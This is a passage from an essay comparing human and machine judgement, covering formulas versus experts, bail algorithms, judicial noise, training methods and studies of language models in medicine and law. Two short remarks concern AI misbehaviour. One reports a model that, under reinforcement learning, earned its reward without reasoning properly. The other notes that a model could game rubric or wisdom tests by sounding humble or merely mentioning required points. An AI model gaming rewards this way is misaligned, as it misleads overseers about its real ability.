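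People's most likely advantage over machines is the sense of how things tend to go that they get from living, which Telling the Future says language models lack. Its author used to think this mattered more in forecasting. He now believes that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long, and that a machine can do the analysis. That explains why bots do well on elections and oil prices, which have a long history to analyse. It gives less reason to expect them to do well on a new kind of company or a war without precedent, where there is little to analyse and a feel for how people behave might count for most. Tournaments contain few such questions, and those that take decades to settle can't yet show whether people have an edge.

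## How good human judgement is

Since the 1940s, psychologists have compared formulas with professionals who deal with people every day, and the formulas have usually predicted behaviour at least as well. A machine that only has to match people may therefore not have to judge very well, at least on the kinds of decision that researchers can score.

### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical rules with experts, mostly clinical psychologists. In one study, counsellors predicted the marks of first-year university students after interviewing each for 45 minutes and looking at school grades and several aptitude tests. A formula that used only the grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein,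 2009) reports that the rules were more accurate in almost every comparison, although they used only part of the information the experts had.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing experts with statistical methods at predicting health and behaviour. The statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, but the statistical methods had the advantage of costing almost nothing to run. More experienced experts did no better against the statistical methods than less experienced ones.

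### Bail

Bail decisions provide a much larger test. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so their job was largely prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues took the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and trained an algorithm to predict this risk from facts such as the current charge and criminal record.

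Comparing the algorithm with the judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might jail a man with a short record because he has clearly packed a bag to flee. The algorithm would release him, since men with similar records usually return to court, and the data can't show whether the judge or the algorithm was right.

Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so both kinds see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten the algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. They then compare the later behaviour of the remaining 80 with that of the strict judge's 80. The algorithm releases only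 people the lenient judge released, so no outcomes are missing.

In the real data, they started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges:

| Who else goes to jail | Rise in jailing rate | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| The people stricter judges chose | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| The riskiest first, until missed dates fall as much | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| The riskiest first, until jailing rises as much | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

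The stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk. They could have got the same result by jailing about half as many extra people if they had chosen the riskiest. Judges also released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court.

If the algorithm ranked every defendant, it would also release some whom even lenient judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. On this assumption, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.8% fewer people without increasing missed dates. (Kleinberg and colleagues call the first figure a reduction in "crime", but for New York they use that word to mean failure to appear.) These estimates are less secure than those in the table, because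 judges may have noticed things that the records omit, such as packed bags. The results were qualitatively similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see.

Aims such as treating racial groups fairly or preventing violence, which the judges may also have had, don't easily explain their results. The algorithm could reduce jailing, missed court dates and racial disparities at the same time, and ranking people by their risk of missing court also reduced violent crime.

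### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Meehl knew that a formula can miss something obvious. His example was a professor who goes to the cinema nearly every Friday. A formula will predict that he'll go this Friday too, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. People might therefore do best by following the formula except when they know a decisive fact that it leaves out.

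Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges handled 37,855 cases and saw an algorithm's recommendation in each. The algorithm was a simple points system based on facts such as age and previous arrests. Judges overruled it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended jail.

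Some judges overruled it only because they were more lenient or stricter in general, which is a difference in values rather than skill. Release rates ran from about 70% to over 95%. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge j with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ_j = M_j − M_algorithm.

M_j is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and M_algorithm is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the same number of defendants to release. A positive Δ_j means that the judge's choices led to a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm's would have. To estimate M_algorithm, the researchers plotted judges' misconduct rates against their release rates for defendants below a given risk score, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release all of them.

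An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random, though the second figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the jailed defendants were safer than the released ones, but the margin of error is wide enough that the jailed defendants may have been somewhat riskier.

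Other professions show a similar pattern. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. They also cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues, which found that most departures from the guidelines for a common heart rhythm disorder were not justified by measurable differences between patients. This gives some reason to doubt that Mary's doctor improves on the guidelines whenever she departs from them.

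But about 10% of the bail judges beat the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so this wasn't just luck. Years on the bench, a law degree and political affiliation didn't predict which judges beat the algorithm, but former police officers were less likely to.

To find out what this minority knew, Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were very probably worse than the algorithm with the rest. The two groups overruled it about equally often and used the facts in its score in almost the same way, but they used other information differently. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an address in another state, neither of which is a strong predictor of risk. They were also more likely to release people with real warning signs, such as a violent charge. After a case in which an unrelated defendant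 had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones put more on demographic facts such as race.

Judges in this city usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing that lasted under five minutes. The stronger judges therefore probably weren't relying on defendants' faces, and a machine could have read most of what they read. But when the researchers added details from the reports to a statistical model of the stronger judges' decisions, the model recovered little of their advantage, so some of what they knew remains unexplained.

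The algorithm outperformed the typical judge but not the best judges, so whether it had reached human level here depends on which judges it is compared with. A more sophisticated algorithm outperformed an estimated 95% of judges.

### Disagreement over identical cases

People lose to formulas partly because their judgements are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same risks independently. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, as when one underwriter quotes $10,000 and another $17,600.

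In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges gave sentences for 16 invented cases. Only three cases produced a unanimous decision on whether to send the offender to prison. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same case.

For predictions with a right answer, inconsistency adds to error in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise².

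Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around it. Someone whose guesses are right on average can still do badly if the guesses are scattered. The sentencing study had no right answers to compare sentences with, so it could measure noise but not bias. The noise had two sources of about equal size. Some judges were harsher overall (a standard deviation of 2.4 years), and judges also differed over which cases deserved harsher sentences (another 2.4 years). The squares of these two figures add up to the square of the total noise, which was 3.4 years.

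A simple model of an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert because it removes the noise in them. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 personality scores. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers to capture how much weight that clinician usually gave each score. For nearly every clinician, the formula diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinician did. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly found that an algorithm trained to predict judges' bail decisions made better decisions than the judges, so the judges' departures from their usual practice mostly made their decisions worse.

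People can disagree without either being wrong. Two judges may differ over how much mercy a young burglar deserves, and two good doctors might write different prescriptions for the same patient. Written cases also leave out details that might have led people to agree. But a defendant has a fair complaint if his sentence depends on which judge is free that morning, whatever the right sentence is. A fixed formula would give him the same sentence every time, though a biased one would repeat the same mistake for everyone.

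### When intuition works

Gary Klein, the other author of the 2009 paper, built his career studying experts who judge well. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed commanders of fire crews, expecting to find that the commanders compared two options at a time. Usually they thought of only one. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, imagined how the obvious response would work out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They went on to another option only if they couldn't fix the first.

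Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers discussed particular cases with them and found a set of signs the nurses were using. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the signs became part of a training course.

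Researchers in Klein's tradition use a different standard from Meehl's. They mostly identify experts by asking colleagues questions such as whose presence would have kept a fire from spreading so far. This can distinguish excellent commanders from mediocre ones, but it can't show whether either would beat a formula, since nobody had a formula for running a fire crew.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions, though they had expected to disagree about many things and Kahneman had spent most of his career documenting errors of intuition. The environment must be regular enough for present signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. How confident the expert feels is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision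 Making*, describe a broad consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making emerges only under specifiable conditions.

The conditions explain much of the evidence. Fire behaves in regular ways, and a commander soon sees whether the water is working. But a bail judge never learns what the people she jailed would have done if released. When someone she released is arrested again, the new case usually goes to another judge, so she can make thousands of decisions without getting much better.

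Regularity and feedback don't ensure that people will beat machines, because a learning system benefits from them too. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms tend to do better where the signs are so weak that people struggle to find them and weigh them consistently, and where events are so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention. People have their best chance between these extremes, especially when nobody has recorded the signs. The nurses' course shows that this advantage may not last, since a machine can also use a sign once somebody has written it down.

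### The part of the job that comparisons leave out

In nearly all of these tests, somebody had already chosen the question. The counsellors had to predict marks, not decide whether a student was on the right course. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because it was a clear prediction task. Angelova and colleagues point out that the method works less well for sentencing or university admissions, where officials may pursue several goals and a formula usually covers only some of them. So the best evidence comes from decisions with one measurable goal, which require the least practical judgement.

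Comparing machines with experts on prediction favours the machines, because people have already done the rest of the work. Before a formula can predict who will miss court, somebody has to decide that missing court matters, set the options as home or jail, and choose which facts to record. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas that weighted each fact equally often beat experts. The difficult part was knowing which facts to include, and people had done that. In Agrawal and colleagues' distinction between prediction and judgement, these formulas compete with experts on prediction, while people supply most of the judgement.

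The bail judges' decisions suggest what the formulas miss. Besides choosing between release and jail, a judge could send a defendant for drug treatment, forbid him to contact the victim or have someone supervise him. The stronger judges did all of these more often and relied less on demands for money. For defendants with the same score, for example, they ordered supervision 12.8 percentage points more often. Angelova and colleagues don't show that these conditions caused the better results, but working out what would get a defendant back to court is a different problem from estimating how risky he is.

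The comparisons did not test how well people choose goals, questions and options, so it would be wrong to assume that people do this well. Most judges accept the question and options they are given, as the formula does. If professionals are inconsistent and often mistaken where researchers can check them, they may be no better at choosing goals, where mistakes are harder to notice. Mary's doctor might see that the real problem is too many pills, but many doctors had already prescribed them. The comparisons also used fairly simple machines. Current language models can suggest questions and options as well as predict, so a fairer comparison is now possible.

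### Whether the bar moves

The human standard may also change as people hand decisions over to machines. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Judges influenced in this way no longer provide an independent standard, and once they rely on the advice they may lose the ability to decide without it.

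Some philosophers expect practical judgement in general to decline through lack of practice. Aristotle thought that people learn to be generous by repeatedly deciding how much to give, to whom and when, much as they learn a craft. Many adults get such practice at work by deciding whom to hire or lend to, and algorithms are taking over these decisions. These philosophers accept that the algorithms may decide more fairly than people did. But they expect people who no longer weigh such cases to become worse at weighing anything, including decisions at home that they still make themselves. A machine could then reach human level partly because human judgement had declined.

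People could still practise judgement elsewhere, by raising children or running a club. How much skill they would lose also depends on how well their work met Kahneman and Klein's conditions for developing it. A loan officer who seldom found out whether her refusals were mistakes may have learned little from years of refusing people, and so may have little skill to lose. A nurse who stopped watching babies because a monitor did it would have much more to lose.

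Direct evidence that using AI weakens human judgement is scarce, and the best-known study comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. Doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention.

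The study wasn't a randomised trial of exposure to AI, so other changes could explain some or all of the fall. The clinics did far more examinations in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors miss things. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before the AI was introduced. The doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is too short to show whether the effect would last. The study also tested how well doctors spot adenomas on a screen, and a doctor could get worse at that and still be just as good at deciding whether to look for them at all in a woman of 82.

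## Whether judgement can be trained when outcomes are slow, rare or disputed

Engineers can train a machine to spot adenomas because a specialist can check each image and mark the growths. Nobody can check in the same way whether a doctor should examine an 82-year-old woman at all. If the woman skips the examination and lives another ten years in good health, that doesn't prove she was right. People who argue for a ceiling today most often start from this difference. They say that training makes machines better at whatever somebody can check, but nobody can check much of good judgement, so more training won't produce it.

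In Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* (2026), the psychologist Adam Mastroianni thinks training can improve only "objective intelligence", which solves problems with clear boundaries and verifiable answers, such as finding a cube root, and not "subjective intelligence", which deals with vague problems, such as how to live a good life. His main example is writing. Language models' grammar is faultless, but he finds their prose lifeless and can't put a number on what is wrong with it. "You can't minimize what you can't measure," he writes, and he doesn't expect bigger models to help.

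This argument overlooks that training can improve abilities nobody measures. Engineers who train a model to predict text measure only its predictions, yet models trained this way have also learned to translate and summarise. Mastroianni can also tell good prose from bad, and he names three other writers who share his low opinion of machine writing. If skilled readers agree, their choices between two paragraphs are a crude and expensive measurement of quality. If they disagree, it is harder to say that the machine falls short of a human standard.

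People also need feedback to learn judgement. Kahneman and Klein made it a condition for trusting intuition, and bail judges who get little of it can decide thousands of cases without improving much. A lack of feedback would therefore keep machines below human level only if people could learn judgement in some other way that machines can't.

### What each kind of training can teach

Developers have several ways to tell a model how well it is doing, and each would teach it something different about Mary's prescription.

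The easiest way to train judgement in these cases is imitation. A model that learns to predict medical writing learns what doctors tend to prescribe for patients like Mary and what reasons they give. Case discussions, court rulings and letters of advice record a great deal of judgement. But they often leave out how things turned out, and a model that imitates them well also copies common mistakes.

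Developers can also ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second network to predict these preferences, and train the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. This can teach qualities that nobody can define, such as tact. But the raters see only the answer, not what happens to the patient who follows it, and they may prefer an answer because it sounds confident. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* that ratings are expensive and that one person's preferences may not match a whole community's. When raters disagree about how many drugs Mary should take, the model tends to learn the more popular view.

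For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer. One common method has the model attempt each problem several times, then trains it to make the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. This could teach a model to calculate Mary's risks correctly, but it can't teach anything if every attempt gets the same score. Suppose only one attempt in 1,000 treats her remark about dying as important. A group of eight attempts has about a 0.8% chance of including at least one that does, so training will hardly ever have a good attempt to reinforce. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a model may need exponentially many scored attempts to improve much on what it learned from its data. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

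Scoring guides extend this approach to open questions. A doctor might list the points a good answer should cover, such as asking what Mary fears most, checking her risk of falling and considering which drugs to stop. Another model then scores each answer against the list. Such a guide can teach good habits, but McDowell's objection to codes of kindness applies to it, because some cases will call for something that isn't on the list. A model could also earn the point for falls by mentioning them, without changing what it prescribes.

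David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that machines should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They think human ratings impose a ceiling, because a system can't discover better strategies that its raters don't recognise as better. Strong Go players might well have marked down AlphaGo's move 37, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from signals such as a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep.

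If a tablet makes Mary dizzy, she will know within weeks. Strokes are much rarer. To have an 80% chance of confirming a benefit as small as the one in the blood-pressure trials, researchers would have to follow about 1,800 patients in each group for about four years. No family doctor sees that many patients like Mary. A machine could learn from that many across thousands of clinics, provided it had a way to allow for differences between the patients who got the drug and those who didn't. So when outcomes are slow and rare, machines may eventually have better feedback than any single doctor.

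A simulator would shorten the wait, but the machine would learn only what the simulator's makers had got right about old age and illness. Even complete records of outcomes don't settle disputes about values. They might show that a drug prevents one stroke for every two bad falls it causes, but somebody would still have to decide whether that was worth it for Mary.

### Learning beyond one's teachers

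A model that only imitates people can sometimes surpass them, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence*. They trained small transformers to continue written records of chess games from Lichess, without giving them the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below played at a rating of about 1500.

It managed this only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how a model turns probabilities into choices. If the model gives move y a probability of q_y, then at temperature τ it picks y with a probability proportional to

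q_y^(1/τ).

Suppose an imitator gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 1 it picks them at those rates, but at 0.1 it picks the first more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each teacher contributes equally, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them, because its results are an average of theirs. At a very low temperature it always picks the most popular move, as if the teachers had voted.

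Voting helps when people make different mistakes. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837,

or about 84%. If all five make the same errors, they are always right together or wrong together, so the majority is right 70% of the time, and the gain vanishes. Voting can even do harm. In cases so misleading that each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent judges is right about 32% of the time.

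Weak chess players blunder in many different ways, so the most popular move is often better than the one a particular player would choose. This advantage shrinks as players improve. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves in the second model's training data were less varied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't account for the difference between 1500 and 2000 players.

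Similarly, Goldberg's formulas beat the clinicians they imitated because they removed inconsistency. A model that imitates doctors could avoid many of their slips, such as forgetting that two drugs interact. But if most doctors follow the guideline for each of Mary's conditions separately, they will prescribe ten drugs, and lowering the model's temperature only makes it more likely to do the same.

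Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of errors "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can surpass its teachers. It can learn which teacher to follow on each subject ("skill selection"), or extend what the teachers know to cases that none of them could handle ("skill generalization"). A model that imitates both kidney specialists and experts on falls might then advise Mary better than either could alone. But Abreu and colleagues studied this with simulated experts, and Zhang and colleagues say their chess result is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts. Correcting a mistake that all the teachers share usually requires another source of information, such as outcomes.

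### Attempts to train judgement directly

Forecasting is a good place to try this because events eventually supply the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the wait by training a model on questions about events that had already happened, but only after its original training data ended. They used other models to turn about 248,000 news articles into short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, and kept about 52,000 questions. Much of the work was in cleaning the questions, since over 40% of the ones they had selected contained the answer, and training on questions with such leaks made the model worse.

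The model had to give an answer and state its confidence, q. Chandak and colleagues scored it with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a chance q, its expected score is 2pq − q². The model scores best by stating the true chance, but the expected score is then only p², or 0.01 for an answer with a 10% chance. A model trained on this score gained little by guessing at hard questions, and it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a point for every correct answer reduced that to about 4%. When only correct answers were rewarded, the model's stated confidence became so unreliable that it would have scored better by always stating zero.

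The final model, with 8 billion parameters, got a better Brier score on 302 new questions than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. Its confidence also became more reliable on three tests of factual and scientific knowledge unrelated to forecasting.

Later experiments also trained models to look for evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model search a news archive and forecast the same event on several dates, using only articles published by each date. One outcome could then provide feedback on several forecasts. On 230 later events, the model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score, summed over all possible answers, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. Swapping evidence between the trained and untrained models showed that training had improved both the search for evidence and the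 use of it.

Some reported successes are weaker than they sound. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that finished ahead of four much more expensive ones, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). But the questions were yes-or-no, so always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either model. The market price, which Afifi and colleagues hid from the models, scored 0.189. Training did cut by 31% the gap between the small model's stated confidence and how often it was right. It seems to have improved the model's calibration more than its knowledge of the world.

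Other researchers have tried to train research taste, which means judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs of past ideas to predict which of two would work better. It was right on 64.4% of questions about language processing, while human experts were right on 48.9%, no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% for a small model trained on 11,488 pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Reinforcement learning alone led the small model to earn the reward without reasoning properly, so its developers first had to train it on examples of reasoning.

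Tong and colleagues used citations to measure a paper's success. They paired papers from the same field and period, showed a model the titles and abstracts, and rewarded it for picking the one with more citations. After training on pairs from all fields, their best model picked correctly 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7%. They counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the more cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training also raised scores on papers published after the training period, and raised them by 8 to 12 points on pairs of papers by the same author.

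To find out whether this judgement carries over, Tong and colleagues trained another version on computer science alone:

| Field | Before training | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |

Training on computer science alone produced between a third and two-fifths of the gain in mathematics and physics that training on all fields did. So some of what the model learned was general, but it needed examples from each field to learn the rest. It is also uncertain whether other skills carry over. One paper's conclusion is its title, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026).

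Citations measure popularity as well as merit, so if a field neglects a good question, the model will learn to undervalue it too. Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of their judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. Three language models rated its ideas above those of its untrained predecessor 81.5% of the time, but nobody tested the ideas by carrying out the research.

All these experiments train prediction, and none tests whether a better forecaster also makes better decisions, or whether a model that predicts what researchers will cite can identify when those researchers are working on the wrong problem.

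### Knowing when to trust one's own judgement

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) argues that metacognition is the main thing machines lack. It describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve, such as those where the values at stake have no common scale or the situation is far outside anyone's experience. Mary's case has both features, since she has to weigh a longer life against a simpler one, and the kidney trials enrolled patients unlike her.

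Johnson and colleagues describe a wise person as someone who has rules of thumb and stories about how things tend to go, and who also knows how to manage them. Managing them includes looking for missing facts, choosing between conflicting rules, and noticing when a rule gives an absurd result. They give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more" are both good rules, and Daphne is skilled at recognising which one applies.

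They argue that ordinary training may not teach this, because it scores a model's answers and not how it reached them. They suggest first training a model to recognise what a situation calls for, such as admitting ignorance, and then to act accordingly. Alternatively, developers could train the explanation and the action together, comparing them with what a wise person would do. They also propose changes to the systems themselves, such as a rule that makes a model stop and consult an outside source when its confidence falls below a certain level.

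Chandak and colleagues' results show that developers can already train one part of metacognition, knowing how confident to be. But scoring confidence requires questions with known answers, and there is no known answer to when Daphne should defer to her colleague. A critic could add that choosing the right strategy also takes judgement, so a model would still have to learn judgement under this proposal. The proposal would still help if choosing a strategy were easier to learn than solving each problem directly, but nobody has shown that it is.

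Johnson and colleagues would start testing machines for wisdom with dilemmas that psychologists already use to study wise reasoning in people. They would rewrite the dilemmas so that the new versions couldn't have appeared in a model's training data, and add enough detail to make the context matter. People would then score the model's reasoning against fixed criteria, and other models could take over the scoring if their scores were similar to those people gave. Johnson and colleagues admit that no such test can replace real-world experience, and they want developers to introduce these systems slowly.

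A model could do well on such a test by learning to sound humble. A test that limits how often the model can ask for help would be harder to fake. Suppose a model would get 20 out of 100 medical cases wrong and may refer 20 of them to a specialist. If it chose at random, it would refer only four of its mistakes on average, whereas a model that could perfectly predict its mistakes would refer all 20. Doctors could take the same test to provide a human standard for comparison.

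This works only for cases with an agreed answer. Where good doctors disagree, as they might over Mary's statin, researchers could ask the system to predict how a panel of doctors would split. A system that predicted a unanimous panel would be wrong about the case, whatever treatment it recommended.

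## How AI systems judge individual cases

Most studies of AI judgement need a single standard to score against, even though good doctors may disagree about the same case. Researchers usually give a language model a written case, ask for a decision, and compare it with what ordinary people decided, what experts recommended or, more rarely, what happened afterwards. The same model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

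### Deciding what to do for a patient

Studies of treatment decisions come closer to practical judgement than studies of diagnosis, because a diagnosis usually has a right answer and the next step in treatment often doesn't. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors five written cases and let a random half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual sources. Graders marked the answers using a guide written by experts. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.

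*Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later model, OpenAI's o1-preview, had a median score of 86% on the same five cases, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for doctors without AI. The guide awarded points for things the experts wanted to see in an answer. A busy doctor may do the right thing without writing all of it down, so the doctors' score doesn't mean they would have mistreated two patients in three. A model that writes at length misses fewer points. The scores therefore show that o1-preview knew what experts consider important, but not necessarily that it would choose well.

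*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm that medical advice from AI models could cause. It used 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Of the 31 models tested, the worst gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 22% of cases. In about three-quarters of the errors, a model failed to recommend something the patient needed. The best models still scored nearly 10 points higher on safety than generalist doctors.

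In clinics, AI has mostly advised clinicians, who still make the decisions. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health worked with OpenAI on the study. A tool built on GPT-4o read the clinician's notes during a visit and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But about 4% of patients in each group said afterwards that they didn't feel better, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. Most people who visit such a clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a real benefit could easily have been too small to detect.

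### Following the law and doing justice

Judges sometimes have to choose between applying a rule strictly and making allowances for the person in front of them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o with an experiment that 31 American federal judges had already done. The case was an invented appeal over war crimes, in four versions that varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. None of the prompts Posner and Saran tried made the model decide more like a judge. Only about eight judges saw each version, so the result for judges is much less certain than the model's.

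In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a case in which the court had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, whereas the AI applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. "Mistake" here means any departure from the law, but where the law sets a flexible standard rather than a firm rule, a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be using her discretion.

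Posner suspects that this consistency is partly a weakness. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in the lecture the law school describes. But the judges' sympathy may not have been wisdom. A judge might be sympathetic because they see that a strict reading of the law would be unjust in this case, or just because they like the defendant, and we can't tell which from the experiment. Posner and Saran say that whether the model judged better or worse than the human judges may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for.

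*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) comes closer to testing judgement because it examines how models handle conflicts between law and justice. It compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict a judge's decision, but they stayed far more rigid than people.

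This resembles the rigidity that Groff and Symons expected from machines that have to rank competing considerations. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models playing jurors with assigned backgrounds responded to defendants' emotional statements, sometimes to the defendant's disadvantage, so the rigidity doesn't seem to come from an inability to notice sympathetic facts. The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments seem to have treated the instruction as settling which considerations counted, when the difficult part was deciding how much weight to give each one. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have lost this habit.

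Posner also objects that nobody can be sure the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. This matters in law because higher courts review the reasons for a decision as well as the result. He says much the same about human judges, who publish an "official story" of formal legal reasoning that may differ from how they actually decided. Models learn from that story. With a human judge, though, a court can at least question her colleagues or look at her record.

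### What counts as reasonable

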